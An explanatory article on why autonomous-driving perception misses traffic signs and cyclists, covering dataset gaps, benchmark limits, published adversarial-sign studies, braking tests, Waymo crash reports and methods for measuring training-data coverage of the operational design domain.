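Each dataset leaves out some of the signs that a car is most likely to miss. The GTSRB team filmed signs of 70 classes, then dropped every class with too few physical signs and every sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames. At 25 frames a second, the frame minimum excludes any sign visible for less than 1.2 seconds, such as one that a truck hid until the last moment. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested their network only on classes with at least 100 examples, so their scores cover about a fifth of the classes.

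The Mapillary team set quotas of 20% of the images each for North America, Europe and Asia, 15% each for South America and Oceania, and 10% for Africa. It gave priority to images in which an existing detector had found a sign, which may favour signs that are easy to detect. Annotators then added an average of two or three missing signs per image, but they only had to add signs more than 10 pixels across. A stop sign 100 metres away in a Tencent panorama would be right at that limit.

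An uneven dataset can bias a model towards the classes that are common in it. In the GTSRB competition, a simple statistical classifier often mistook other round signs for speed limit signs, which Stallkamp and colleagues attribute to the large share of speed limit signs in the data. Another simple method, which trained each of its 500 parts on a different random sample, did not show this bias.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues measured the effect on newer models. They merged many sign datasets into TS-1M, a collection of more than a million images in 454 classes, and trained 19 models on it. The table shows the percentage of cropped signs that four of the models classified correctly.

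| Model | All test images | Classes with fewer than 40 test images | Signs under 30 × 30 pixels | Regions and datasets left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (an older standard network) | 92.6 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| MobileNetV3 (built for small computers) | 92.7 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer image network) | 94.3 | 87.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CLIP (first trained on pictures with text) | 95.3 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.5 |

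ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 are practically equal on the whole test set, but MobileNetV3 is almost three points worse on rare classes. A developer who compared only the overall scores would miss this difference. Even these classes are not very rare. TS-1M has about 4.4 training images for every test image, so a class with 39 test images has roughly 170 for training, including artificially altered copies. The results are weak evidence of how well either model would recognize a sign that appears in the training data only twice or not at all.

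### Moving to another country

Traffic signs differ between countries, and sometimes the same design means different things. A yellow diamond gives drivers right of way in Germany, but in the United States it warns of a hazard. A model trained on only one country's signs can therefore detect a foreign sign with high confidence and still get its meaning wrong.

To test such moves, Zhao and colleagues retrained every model ten times. Each time they left out one dataset and, if it came from a single region, all other training images from that region, then tested the model on the omitted dataset. ResNet50 scored 94.9% on German signs but only 84.6% on Polish ones, while CLIP scored 97.2% on the Polish signs.

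CLIP's advantage may come partly from its initial training on a huge collection of pictures and captions. The exclusions apply only to the later training on TS-1M, so the initial collection may have included Polish signs. But the initial training was not enough by itself, since CLIP classified only 6.6% of the signs correctly from their class names without any training on TS-1M.

For many countries, developers have little public data to run such a test. Zhao and colleagues list 22 earlier sign datasets, of which none is specific to a country in Africa or Oceania and only one, from Brazil, covers South America. They label one dataset British although its title is "British columbia traffic signs", so developers should check where the images come from before relying on the region labels.

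Foreign data can help a detector if the developer also has local data. Ertler and colleagues trained a detector on Chinese signs and measured an average precision of 91.3. When they trained it first on the worldwide Mapillary images and then on the Chinese ones, average precision rose to 97.6. Most of the gain came from small and large signs rather than medium ones.

### What a GTSRB score measures

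The winning entry in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) competition, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. Human participants averaged 98.84%, and the best individual scored 99.22%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which runs the benchmark, now lists a network with 99.71% on its public leaderboard. Both networks' scores are higher than the human ones, but they don't establish that computers recognise signs better than people outside the benchmark, or that the problem is solved.

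Each test image in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a crop with a sign in the middle, so the model doesn't have to find the sign, which is the harder part of the job on a road. A sign 33 pixels wide fills less than 0.03% of an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and a detector has to find it among shopfronts, brake lights and advertisements. If the detector finds only 80% of the signs, the system can recognize at most 80% of them, even with a perfect classifier. GTSRB also contains no crops without signs, so it doesn't test whether a model can reject other objects, such as billboards.

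The comparison with people is also narrow. The participants looked at isolated crops, many blurred or dark, and clicked on one of 43 classes. A driver on the road sees the whole scene, and the sign grows larger as the car approaches.

A separate German benchmark does test detection in whole images, but it contains only 900 of them, and methods had reached 100% on it by 2016. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is also unrepresentative, because the detector only has to find signs from four broad categories.

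TS-1M is much larger and more varied than GTSRB, but its scores also come from cropped images of signs. Zhao and colleagues also drove a test car along a 1.4-kilometre route on a university campus, where the system placed 34 signs on a map. This test showed that the parts work together, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the signs the system missed.

### Tests with degraded images

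Waiting for fog or snow is slow, so researchers also degrade clear images artificially and measure how much worse a model performs. Michaelis and colleagues applied this method to object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection: Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming* (2019). They published a benchmark and a program that can corrupt any image.

The method makes comparisons fair because the original and degraded images show the same scene. It works best for effects that change the whole picture, such as noise, blur or fog. Artificial snowflakes make a sign harder to see, but they do not reproduce wet snow stuck to its face, so a detector could do well on the benchmark's snow images and still miss every snow-covered sign.

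The more recent tests on TS-1M use signs that were already hard to read. Zhao and colleagues selected crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, and all 19 models did worse on them than on the full test set. The drop ranged from 2.2 percentage points for CLIP to 8.3 for MAE. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the small crops may also contain a different mix of classes.

Models that combine images and text can misclassify signs when the text differs from what they saw in training. CLIP classified 95.5% of signs correctly when it received only class names, as it had in training. Adding descriptions of typical scenes and traffic rules to the text lowered its accuracy to 67.4% on the same images. Training with those descriptions raised it to 95.8%. Engineers who change the text prompt after training should therefore repeat the sign tests.

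### Deliberately altered signs

Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether someone could make cars miss a sign by altering it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues report that after they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, a classifier assigned it the wrong class they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

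In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the altered signs of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They believed that the effect depended on viewing distance, so a car would misread the sign over only a small part of its approach. A further reply that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, used data that Eykholt's team had shared.

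Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) showed that two standard detectors could be fooled, including with physical objects, although this took large changes to the images. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting individual frames instead of whole approaches to a sign. If a classifier misreads an altered sign in 84.8% of frames, a car that records 20 frames as it approaches still reads the sign correctly in about three of them. Whether the car misses the sign depends on how its software uses those three correct readings.

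Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods of altering a sign to hide it from a detector, including one by Eykholt's team, and developed the alterations on two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times.

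The car displayed the right sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The alterations had an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for alterations transferred from one detector to another.

The low rate is reassuring, but the tests were limited. The cars drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before the sign, compared with less than four seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, which gives its camera far more chances to read the sign. The researchers also judged success by the car's display, so the tests do not show whether a car would have braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States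 in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars displayed the sign correctly in every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. These cars seem to store the sign with its position and delete it only after passing that position.

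With such a memory, one correct reading can be enough. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to read an altered stop sign, and the alteration works half the time. The car misses the sign only if the alteration works all ten times, or in one approach out of 1,024. When the researchers took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even if the attacker had full access to the model.

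Memory helps in the same way when a truck or glare hides a sign for part of the approach, but not when snow covers the sign the whole time, because the car never gets a reading to store.

The same memory makes false alarms more serious. If a car has a 1% chance of mistaking a billboard for a real sign in each of ten independent readings, it will store a false sign in almost 10% of approaches. A developer could require several matching readings before the car stores a sign, but the car would then miss more signs visible only briefly.

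Memory may not explain why so few alterations worked on the commercial cars. The one car that showed no memory detected the stop sign in all six attempts to hide it, while the car that failed twice did remember stop signs. The manufacturers' models may instead differ too much from the public detectors the researchers used to develop the alterations.

A rule that keeps a sign in memory until the car has passed it also works only if the sign does not change. A road worker may turn a sign from "stop" to "slow" while a car waits in front of it, and a car that relied only on its first reading would stay stopped.

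## Why cyclists are missed or misjudged

Cyclists are harder to detect and classify than stop signs, which keep the same shape and stay in place. A cyclist's outline changes with the direction she is riding, and parked cars often hide part of it. She looks much like a pedestrian from the waist up but moves faster. These differences also make her path harder to predict.

### Outline, distance and speed

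A bicycle and its rider are about 1.8 metres long but only about 0.6 metres wide, a third of the width of a car. The model has to learn to recognise them from the side, from behind and from every angle in between.

A narrow object also returns few lidar points. Suppose a lidar sends out a beam every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically. The table gives the largest number of beams that could hit each object.

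| Object | At 50 metres | At 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Car from behind | 44 | 11 |
| Cyclist from behind | 17 | 4 |
| Cyclist from the side | 50 | 13 |

Real cyclists return fewer lidar points than this, especially from the side, because many beams pass between the spokes and through the frame. Four points at 100 metres could equally well come from a post.

Parked cars hide the wheels and legs that distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian. If the system detects only a head and shoulders above a car roof, it may classify the cyclist as a pedestrian and predict that she will move at walking speed. In three seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 4 metres, while a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers 15. The tracker can correct the forecast by measuring her speed, but this takes several frames, and she may be visible only in the gaps between cars. Speed alone doesn't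 show whether someone is cycling, because a cyclist climbing a hill may be slower than a runner.

### What the datasets count as a cyclist

Datasets differ in how they separate bicycles, riders and pedestrians. In nuScenes, annotators put a bicycle and its rider in one box and label it a bicycle. They use the same class for parked bicycles and record separately whether someone is riding. The Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of Waymo's sensor recordings, also has one box for both, but its class is "cyclist" and excludes parked bicycles. Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, has separate classes for bicycles and bicyclists.

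These rules can create errors unrelated to what the sensors recorded. A detector trained to draw one box around the rider and bicycle may be tested on data that labels each with its own box. If the detector's single box fits neither label closely enough to count as a match, the test records two misses and a false alarm, even though the detector found the cyclist. If the detector outputs two boxes instead, the step that removes duplicates may delete one because they overlap.

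A person walking a bicycle is harder still. The nuScenes rules exclude a person standing beside a bicycle from the bicycle's bounding box, so the two are labeled as a pedestrian and a riderless bicycle. When the person gets on, the two objects become one, and a tracker that handles the change badly may lose the person's history. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost the woman's history whenever it changed her class.

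Datasets also differ in how they classify electric scooter riders. The Waymo Open Dataset counts them as pedestrians, while nuScenes puts them in a rare class with other users of small vehicles. If a model learns to treat scooter riders as pedestrians, its forecasts must allow for some pedestrians travelling at 20 kilometres an hour.

#### How many there are, and how well detectors find them

Bicycles make up about 1% of the labelled boxes in nuScenes, compared with about 42% for cars. At release, Waymo's dataset contained about 6.1 million boxes for vehicles, 2.8 million for pedestrians and 67,000 for cyclists, so cyclists made up about 0.7% of the three classes together. Those 67,000 boxes came from only about 620 tracked cyclists, since each one appears in many frames. A developer who counts boxes may therefore overestimate the number of separate cyclists by a factor of about a hundred.

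CenterPoint, a lidar detector published in 2021, had an average precision of about 85 for cars, 83 for pedestrians and 29 for bicycles on nuScenes. The rarity of bicycles is probably part of the reason, but the same design scored about as well for cyclists as for vehicles on the Waymo Open Dataset, where cyclists are also rare. The two tests differ in several ways. The bicycles in nuScenes include parked ones, which are thin and often stand in tight rows, so the score of 29 doesn't measure how often the detector misses riders. The nuScenes lidar also has fewer beams than Waymo's main one, and Waymo's benchmark accepts a looser fit for cyclists' bounding boxes than for vehicles'.

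#### Unusual bicycles

A dataset with many cyclists may still contain very few of some kinds, since most of the examples are adults on upright bicycles. A recumbent rider sits low, with her feet in front, and a parked car can hide her completely. A cargo bike may have a large box ahead of the rider, and a child's bicycle is much smaller than an adult's. If the system detects a bicycle but not the trailer behind it, the self-driving car may plan a path through the space the trailer occupies.

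Rare kinds of cyclists barely affect a detector's overall score for cyclists. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cyclists, of whom five are pulling trailers. Missing all five lowers the detection rate by only half a percentage point. Adding 10,000 ordinary cyclists to the training data could raise the overall rate without fixing those five misses, so engineers need recordings of cyclists pulling trailers.

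An electric bicycle poses a different difficulty because it can look just like an ordinary one but go faster, even uphill. More training images would not help much, so the forecast has to use the bicycle's measured speed rather than a typical speed for its class.

### Tests of automatic braking

Test organisations measure how well cars brake for cyclists by driving the cars at a bicycle dummy on a closed track. The test covers the whole system from sensor to brakes, but a failed run doesn't show whether the software missed the dummy or braked too late.

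The American motoring organisation AAA tested three cars with driver assistance on. AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022) reports no collisions in 15 runs with a dummy cyclist travelling ahead in the same lane, and five collisions in 15 runs with one crossing the car's path. AAA's *Consumer skepticism toward active driving features justified* (2022) gives the second result as 33%, which is an average across cars that performed very differently. According to Insurance Journal's *Vehicles With Assisted Driving Systems Struggle With Collision Tests* (2022), AAA found that the Subaru Forester failed to detect the crossing cyclist in five runs. That would account for all the collisions and mean that the other two cars, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3, avoided the dummy every time. Subaru told Insurance Journal that it had improved the system for the 2022 Forester.

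A later Forester did do better. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, tested a 2023 Forester and a 2023 Toyota RAV4 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The tests used two arrangements:

| Bicycle target | Car's speed | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing at 15 km/h | 40, 50 and 60 km/h | Day | Avoided or nearly avoided |
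| Moving ahead, slower than the car | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Day | Avoided or nearly avoided |
| Moving ahead, slower than the car | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Night, high beams | Avoided or nearly avoided |
| Moving ahead, slower than the car | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Night, low beams | Slowed only marginally |

At night, switching from high to low beams changed the result, which suggests that the cameras didn't get enough light from the cyclist in time. A car doing 70 kilometres an hour behind a cyclist doing 15 closes the gap at about 15 metres a second. If the system takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 32 metres to avoid hitting the cyclist.

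This failure matters because fatal cyclist crashes often involve a car and a bicycle on parallel paths. Kidd and colleagues examined US crashes between one passenger vehicle and one cyclist from 2018 to 2022. Crossing paths accounted for 56% of police-recorded crashes, but parallel paths accounted for 57% of fatal crashes. In a separate set of 93 crashes with estimated speeds, cars were most often travelling at 20 km/h or less in crossing crashes and at 65 km/h or more in parallel crashes.

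The study estimates that braking systems that performed well in every crossing and parallel scenario could address 28,600 police-reported crashes and 600 fatal crashes a year, about nine in ten of the crashes in its data. These figures count the crashes that fit the scenarios and are not a forecast of how many the two tested cars would prevent.

#### What Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, tests more kinds of encounter. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets these speeds:

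| Encounter | Car's speed | Cyclist's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crosses from the near side | 10–60 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Cyclist crosses from behind parked vehicles on the near side | 10–60 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Cyclist crosses from the far side | 10–60 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Cyclist ahead in the same direction, automatic braking | 20–60 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Cyclist ahead in the same direction, warning to the driver | 50–80 km/h | 20 km/h |
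| Car turns across the cyclist's path | 10–25 km/h | 15 km/h |

The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a random selection. For the cyclist tests, the laboratory normally checks three combinations from the standard range of each scenario and two from a more demanding range.

Euro NCAP's scoring gives much less weight to darkness for cyclists than for pedestrians. It scores day and night separately when a pedestrian crosses the road or walks ahead of the car, but not for cyclists. Nine of the ten points for cyclists come from the standard and more demanding ranges. The last point covers many variations, including darkness, rain, low sun and a cluttered background. For darkness, manufacturers submit evidence from real driving, although Euro NCAP can request a physical test. The cyclist in that test carries realistic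 lighting, so the test wouldn't cover cyclists without lights.

A car could therefore earn most of the cyclist points despite having the weakness that Kidd and colleagues found. A buyer or regulator who wants to know how the car behaves behind a cyclist at night needs the result for that situation rather than the total score.

The physical target is also always an adult on a bicycle. Standing electric scooters, and cyclists with a different shape, colour or accessories, count only towards the last point, and Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's field data for them. The protocol does not require a laboratory test with a cargo bike or a child's bicycle.

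### Reflective clothing

Cyclists often wear reflective clothing so drivers can see them at night. The available tests of its effect on automatic braking used pedestrian dummies, so they provide only indirect evidence about cyclists.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a study in which three 2023 cars drove at 25 miles an hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed on average with low beams, on an unlit road and under the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

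| Dummy's clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for the dummy in reflective strips, although these strips help human drivers recognise a moving person. The jacket helped the Mazda on an unlit road, but under the brighter lighting both cars slowed more for the dummy in black than for the one in the jacket.

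IIHS does not know why the strips caused trouble. The strips may appear as separate bright patches against dark clothing, and the training data may have contained few people who looked like that. They may also overexpose the image. More training images might correct the first problem but not the second. AASHTO Journal reports that AAA also got mixed results with high-visibility clothing when it tested four cars, again with a pedestrian dummy.

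A cyclist's reflective ankle bands and pedal reflectors move in a circle, and the bicycle may also have lights, so the results for cyclists could be better or worse than for pedestrians. The Forester shows why it is risky to apply pedestrian results to cyclists. It stopped for the pedestrian dummy in every unlit run with low beams, but the 2023 Forester in the bicycle tests barely slowed for a bicycle ahead of it at night with low beams. The higher speed in the bicycle tests may explain part of the difference.

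### San Francisco, February 2024

On 6 February 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist at 17th Street and Mississippi Street in San Francisco. In a statement quoted in Wessling's *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (2024), Waymo said a truck had hidden the cyclist, who followed quickly behind it. Reuters' *US agency gathering details on Waymo crash with cyclist* (2024) reported minor injuries and said NHTSA was gathering information and California's Department of Motor Vehicles was reviewing the incident.

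Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2024) gives more detail. The public copy omits the day and the streets, but its description matches this crash. The car had stopped at a four-way stop. A delivery truck coming the other way had arrived first and was already in the junction when the car moved off to go straight ahead. As the car passed the back of the truck, the cyclist came into view, turning sharply left across the car's path. The car detected the cyclist and braked hard but could not stop in time. Waymo listed the car's speed as 11 miles an hour and stated that the cyclist had entered the junction without stopping or yielding.

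On this account, the truck blocked the system's view of the cyclist, and the system detected the cyclist once the truck had passed. Training on more pictures of cyclists would not have helped it detect the cyclist sooner.

A rough calculation shows how little time the car may have had. If the cyclist appears 2.25 metres to the side of the car's path and rides towards it at 4 metres a second, the car has just under 0.6 seconds before the cyclist reaches its path. A car travelling at 11 miles an hour that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared would still be moving at about 7 miles an hour at that point. With an instant reaction, it would still be moving at about 2 miles an hour. If it had moved off at 5 miles an hour, with the same 0.3-second reaction, it would have slowed to about 1 mile an hour.

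In this example, driving more slowly past the truck helps slightly more than a perfect detector. The planner could also make the car wait until the space behind the truck comes into view, in case someone is there. Either precaution would delay the car at busy junctions, where most trucks don't have a cyclist behind them, so the developer has to decide how much delay to accept.

Waymo's account doesn't establish when the cyclist first became visible. An investigator could find out by searching the raw camera and lidar recordings for the first frame that shows any part of the cyclist. If the system took long to react after that frame, part of the fault lies in detection. The investigator should also look at the seconds before the truck hid the cyclist. If the sensors recorded the cyclist riding up behind the truck, the system could have kept track of them and predicted that they would reappear.

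The cyclist's failure to stop affects who was legally at fault, but the event was still foreseeable. Cyclists sometimes follow a vehicle through a junction, and a model that predicts every road user will take turns will be wrong in those cases.

### Collisions in 2025 and 2026

Later crash reports describe collisions with quite different causes. Waymo wrote all of them, and NHTSA has not necessarily confirmed them.

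In two of the collisions, cyclists entered the car's path from the side. A report published by NHTSA (2025) describes a cyclist in Atlanta in September 2025 who rode from a shared trail into the road as a Waymo car approached. The car's listed speed was 19 miles an hour, and the cyclist needed hospital treatment for a minor injury. In San Francisco in June 2025, four cyclists rode into a junction that a Waymo car was entering on a green light, according to NHTSA. The car slowed, and its listed speed was 1 mile an hour. Nobody reported an injury. An investigator would want to know whether the system detected these cyclists early but expected them to give way.

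In two more reports, the car had already stopped for a cyclist. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo car began a right turn and stopped in the crosswalk to yield. NHTSA lists its speed as zero, and the cyclist needed hospital treatment for a minor injury. NHTSA also records that a car in Los Angeles moved off from a stop sign that month, then stopped again to yield to someone on an electric bicycle. These reports show that the system had detected a cyclist, but not whether it did so before moving off or whether it stopped in a sensible place, since a stationary car can still be in the way.

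A car can also endanger cyclists who are not in front of it. In October 2025, a cyclist was closely following a Waymo car in San Francisco when the car braked for stopped traffic and then to prepare for a lane change, according to NHTSA. In May 2026, a Waymo car in the same city collided with an electric bicycle travelling in the same direction while the car was slowing to drop off a passenger with its right indicator on, as reported to NHTSA (2026). Testing how well the system detects cyclists ahead is of little use for such cases. The system has to track riders behind and beside the car and account for how its braking or turning will affect them.

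In March 2026, a passenger in a Waymo car waiting in a queue at a red light in San Francisco opened the rear right door as a cyclist approached in the bicycle lane, according to NHTSA. The cyclist had a minor injury from the collision. Detecting the cyclist prevents this kind of collision only if the system also warns the passenger or keeps the door shut. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) includes a similar scenario, in which the door of a parked car opens into the path of an adult cyclist.

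### Predicting where a cyclist will go

An opening door also endangers a cyclist who avoids it, because she may swerve in front of a car behind her. Suppose she is riding at 5 metres a second past a line of parked cars when a door opens 10 metres ahead. She has two seconds to move about a metre to the left. A forecast that assumes she will keep her current speed and direction has her riding straight through the door. If a car is about to overtake her with a gap of 1.5 metres, the swerve leaves only half a metre.

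A cyclist may swerve to avoid a pothole, a delivery van in the bicycle lane, or the opening door of a parked car. The system can't predict the swerve from her past positions. It has to detect the obstacle, or notice that someone is sitting in the parked car, and connect it to her path. She may look over her shoulder or stretch out an arm before she swerves, but a distant camera may not resolve such small details.

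Swerves are rare enough to have little effect on a model's average prediction score. Suppose one cyclist in 200 swerves by a metre and the others ride straight on. A model that always predicts a straight line has an average sideways error of half a centimetre. That average looks excellent, but the model is wrong by a metre whenever a cyclist swerves, which is when the forecast matters most. Engineers can measure this weakness by scoring encounters with swerves separately.

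When the forecast includes a swerve as one possibility, the planner still has to account for it. If the chance of a swerve is 5%, a planner that considers only the most likely path will overtake too closely. Leaving more space, or staying behind the cyclist until she has passed the door, protects her even when the forecast is uncertain.

Track tests of automatic braking reveal little about this kind of error. Euro NCAP requires a cyclist dummy travelling ahead of the car to stay within 15 centimetres of its planned line. This makes results comparable between cars, but a system that always predicts a straight path will be right in every run. Engineers can test the forecast by replaying recordings of real swerves around opening car doors, stopping each one just after the door starts to open, and checking whether the system gives the cyclist room.

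## How to measure what the training data covers

Developers can only add recordings of swerving cyclists if they know the training data lacks them. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the situations the system will meet in its operational design domain (ODD). To measure it, engineers describe the ODD as a list of attributes, tag each recorded encounter with the attributes that apply, and count the encounters in each slice, or combination of attributes, such as cyclists at night in rain. They then rank the slices with few or no encounters by how often the situation occurs and how much harm a miss could do. They also check whether the tags are right.

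### Describing the operational design domain

An attribute, such as light, is a property that varies between encounters. It has a set of values, such as day, dusk, lit night and unlit night. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value for every attribute. The conditions around a car at one time and place form one tuple, for example (unlit night, rain, cyclist ahead, two-lane road).

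ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) specifies how to build such a list. Its top-level categories are scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The standard also distinguishes the ODD, the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, from the target operational domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. If a city gets snow and the ODD excludes it, the developer doesn't need enough data for the system to drive in snow, but the system still has to recognise snow in time to stop driving.

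A second way to organise the list is the six-layer model, which German researchers first developed for highways. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extends it to cities. The table uses the layer names from *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) and adds an example for each.

| Layer | Example to record |
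|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Stop sign just after a bend |
| 2. Roadside structures | Tree in front of a sign |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Stop sign at roadworks |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Cyclist pulling a trailer |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Low sun |
| 6. Digital information | Wireless warning of a closed road |

The layers work as a checklist. A team that thinks only of weather and road type may forget temporary signs, which the third layer covers. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes a process for designing driving datasets, argues that a dataset's description should also include the vehicle's capabilities and the scenarios in the data. Camera position also matters, because a model trained on images from passenger cars may do worse on a vehicle with a different viewpoint.

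*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends turning the list into a dataset specification, which states what the data must include and how to check that it does. Writing the specification before collecting data makes it harder to redefine the ODD later to fit the data the team recorded.

### Tagging, counting and ranking

Some tags come from people who watch the recordings, and others from software or outside services. *Towards Safer Cities* considers using data from the weather service Open-Meteo and the map OpenStreetMap, but warns that this data may be less accurate than the recordings. For example, a weather service may report rain across a district while the street in the video is dry. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores tagging with vision-language models that have not been trained for the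 task. These models process images and text together.

In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer said that sorting camera data by ODD descriptions can reveal missing data and lead to further collection. Another said that a known gap can still be hard to fill. Images of animals on the road, for example, are hard to collect because someone has to find the few frames that contain them.

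Engineers should count separate encounters rather than images. The training part of the Waymo end-to-end dataset that Xu and colleagues describe has 2,037 segments, each with 20 seconds of video from eight cameras at ten frames a second. That makes about 3.3 million images, but they come from only 2,037 situations. If one segment shows a cyclist with a trailer, it can provide up to 1,600 images of that encounter, all with the same trailer, rider and street.

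Once the counts are ready, the team ranks the gaps. A simple method is to multiply how often a situation occurs (its exposure) by the likely harm from a miss. The numbers below are invented.

| Slice | Encounters per million miles | Harm from a miss (0 to 10) | Exposure × harm | Encounters in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead on an unlit road in rain | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 12 |
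| Stop sign held by a road worker | 60 | 6 | 360 | 9 |
| Parking sign under snow | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0 |

The parking-sign slice ranks last, even though it is the only one that has no examples, because missing a parking sign rarely hurts anyone. The cyclist slice ranks first, although the data already contains 12 such encounters.

The exposure figures should draw on weather records, traffic counts and crash statistics as a separate estimate from the training recordings. If the fleet seldom drives at night, night-time situations will look rare in its data, and the gaps that night driving would fill will rank too low. Engineers should count fatal crashes separately because Kidd and colleagues found that fatal bicycle crashes more often involve parallel paths than crossing ones.

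Multiplication can also rank a very rare but deadly situation very low, so a team may want to set a minimum number of encounters for every slice in which a miss could kill someone.

The last step is to check samples of both the tagged and untagged encounters, because checking only the tagged ones can make a program that misses many cases look good. Suppose a program searches 100,000 encounters and tags 500 as cyclists at night. Reviewers check a sample of the 500 and find that 90% are right, which suggests about 450 real cases. They also check 1,000 of the untagged encounters and find five cyclists at night. At that rate, the 99,500 untagged encounters include about 500 cyclists at night, so the program missed more than half of the roughly 950 real cases.

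### Pairs and triples of attributes

The number of slices grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose a team chooses six attributes (light, weather, type of road user, direction of travel, road type and whatever blocks the view) and gives each one four values. That makes 4⁶, or 4,096, full combinations. Collecting 50 encounters for each would take 204,800 in total, and some combinations hardly ever occur.

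Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead. Six attributes with four values each form 15 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240. One encounter covers 15 of these value pairs because it has a value for every attribute, so about 20 well-chosen encounters can cover all 240.

Pairwise coverage means that every pair of values from different attributes, such as rain and night, occurs together at least once in the data. The data therefore contains at least one example of any pair that causes misses whatever else is in the scene, but one example may not be enough for a model to learn from.

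Data that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that needs three values at once. The data might include a cargo bike on a clear night, a cargo bike in daytime rain and a pedestrian on a rainy night. These encounters cover all three pairs, but none shows a cargo bike on a rainy night, when reflections from the wet road may hide its unusual outline. The six attributes have 1,280 triples of values, and each encounter covers 20 of them. Twenty encounters can cover at most 400 triples, which leaves at least 880 without an example.

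The 2023 Subaru Forester may have had such a failure in the IIHS tests. It barely slowed for a bicycle ahead at night with low beams. It did much better with high beams or with a pedestrian dummy, although the pedestrian tests used lower speeds.

Covering every triple of all six attributes may be impractical, but a team can do it for the attributes most likely to interact. Light, weather and type of road user have only 64 combinations. The team should first remove any that can't occur in the ODD, so that nobody spends time looking for them.

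### Measuring distance from the training images

Another approach compares images using a neural network instead of an attribute list. The network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called its features, and similar images tend to get similar features. If a new image's features are far from those of every training image, the training data probably contains nothing like it.

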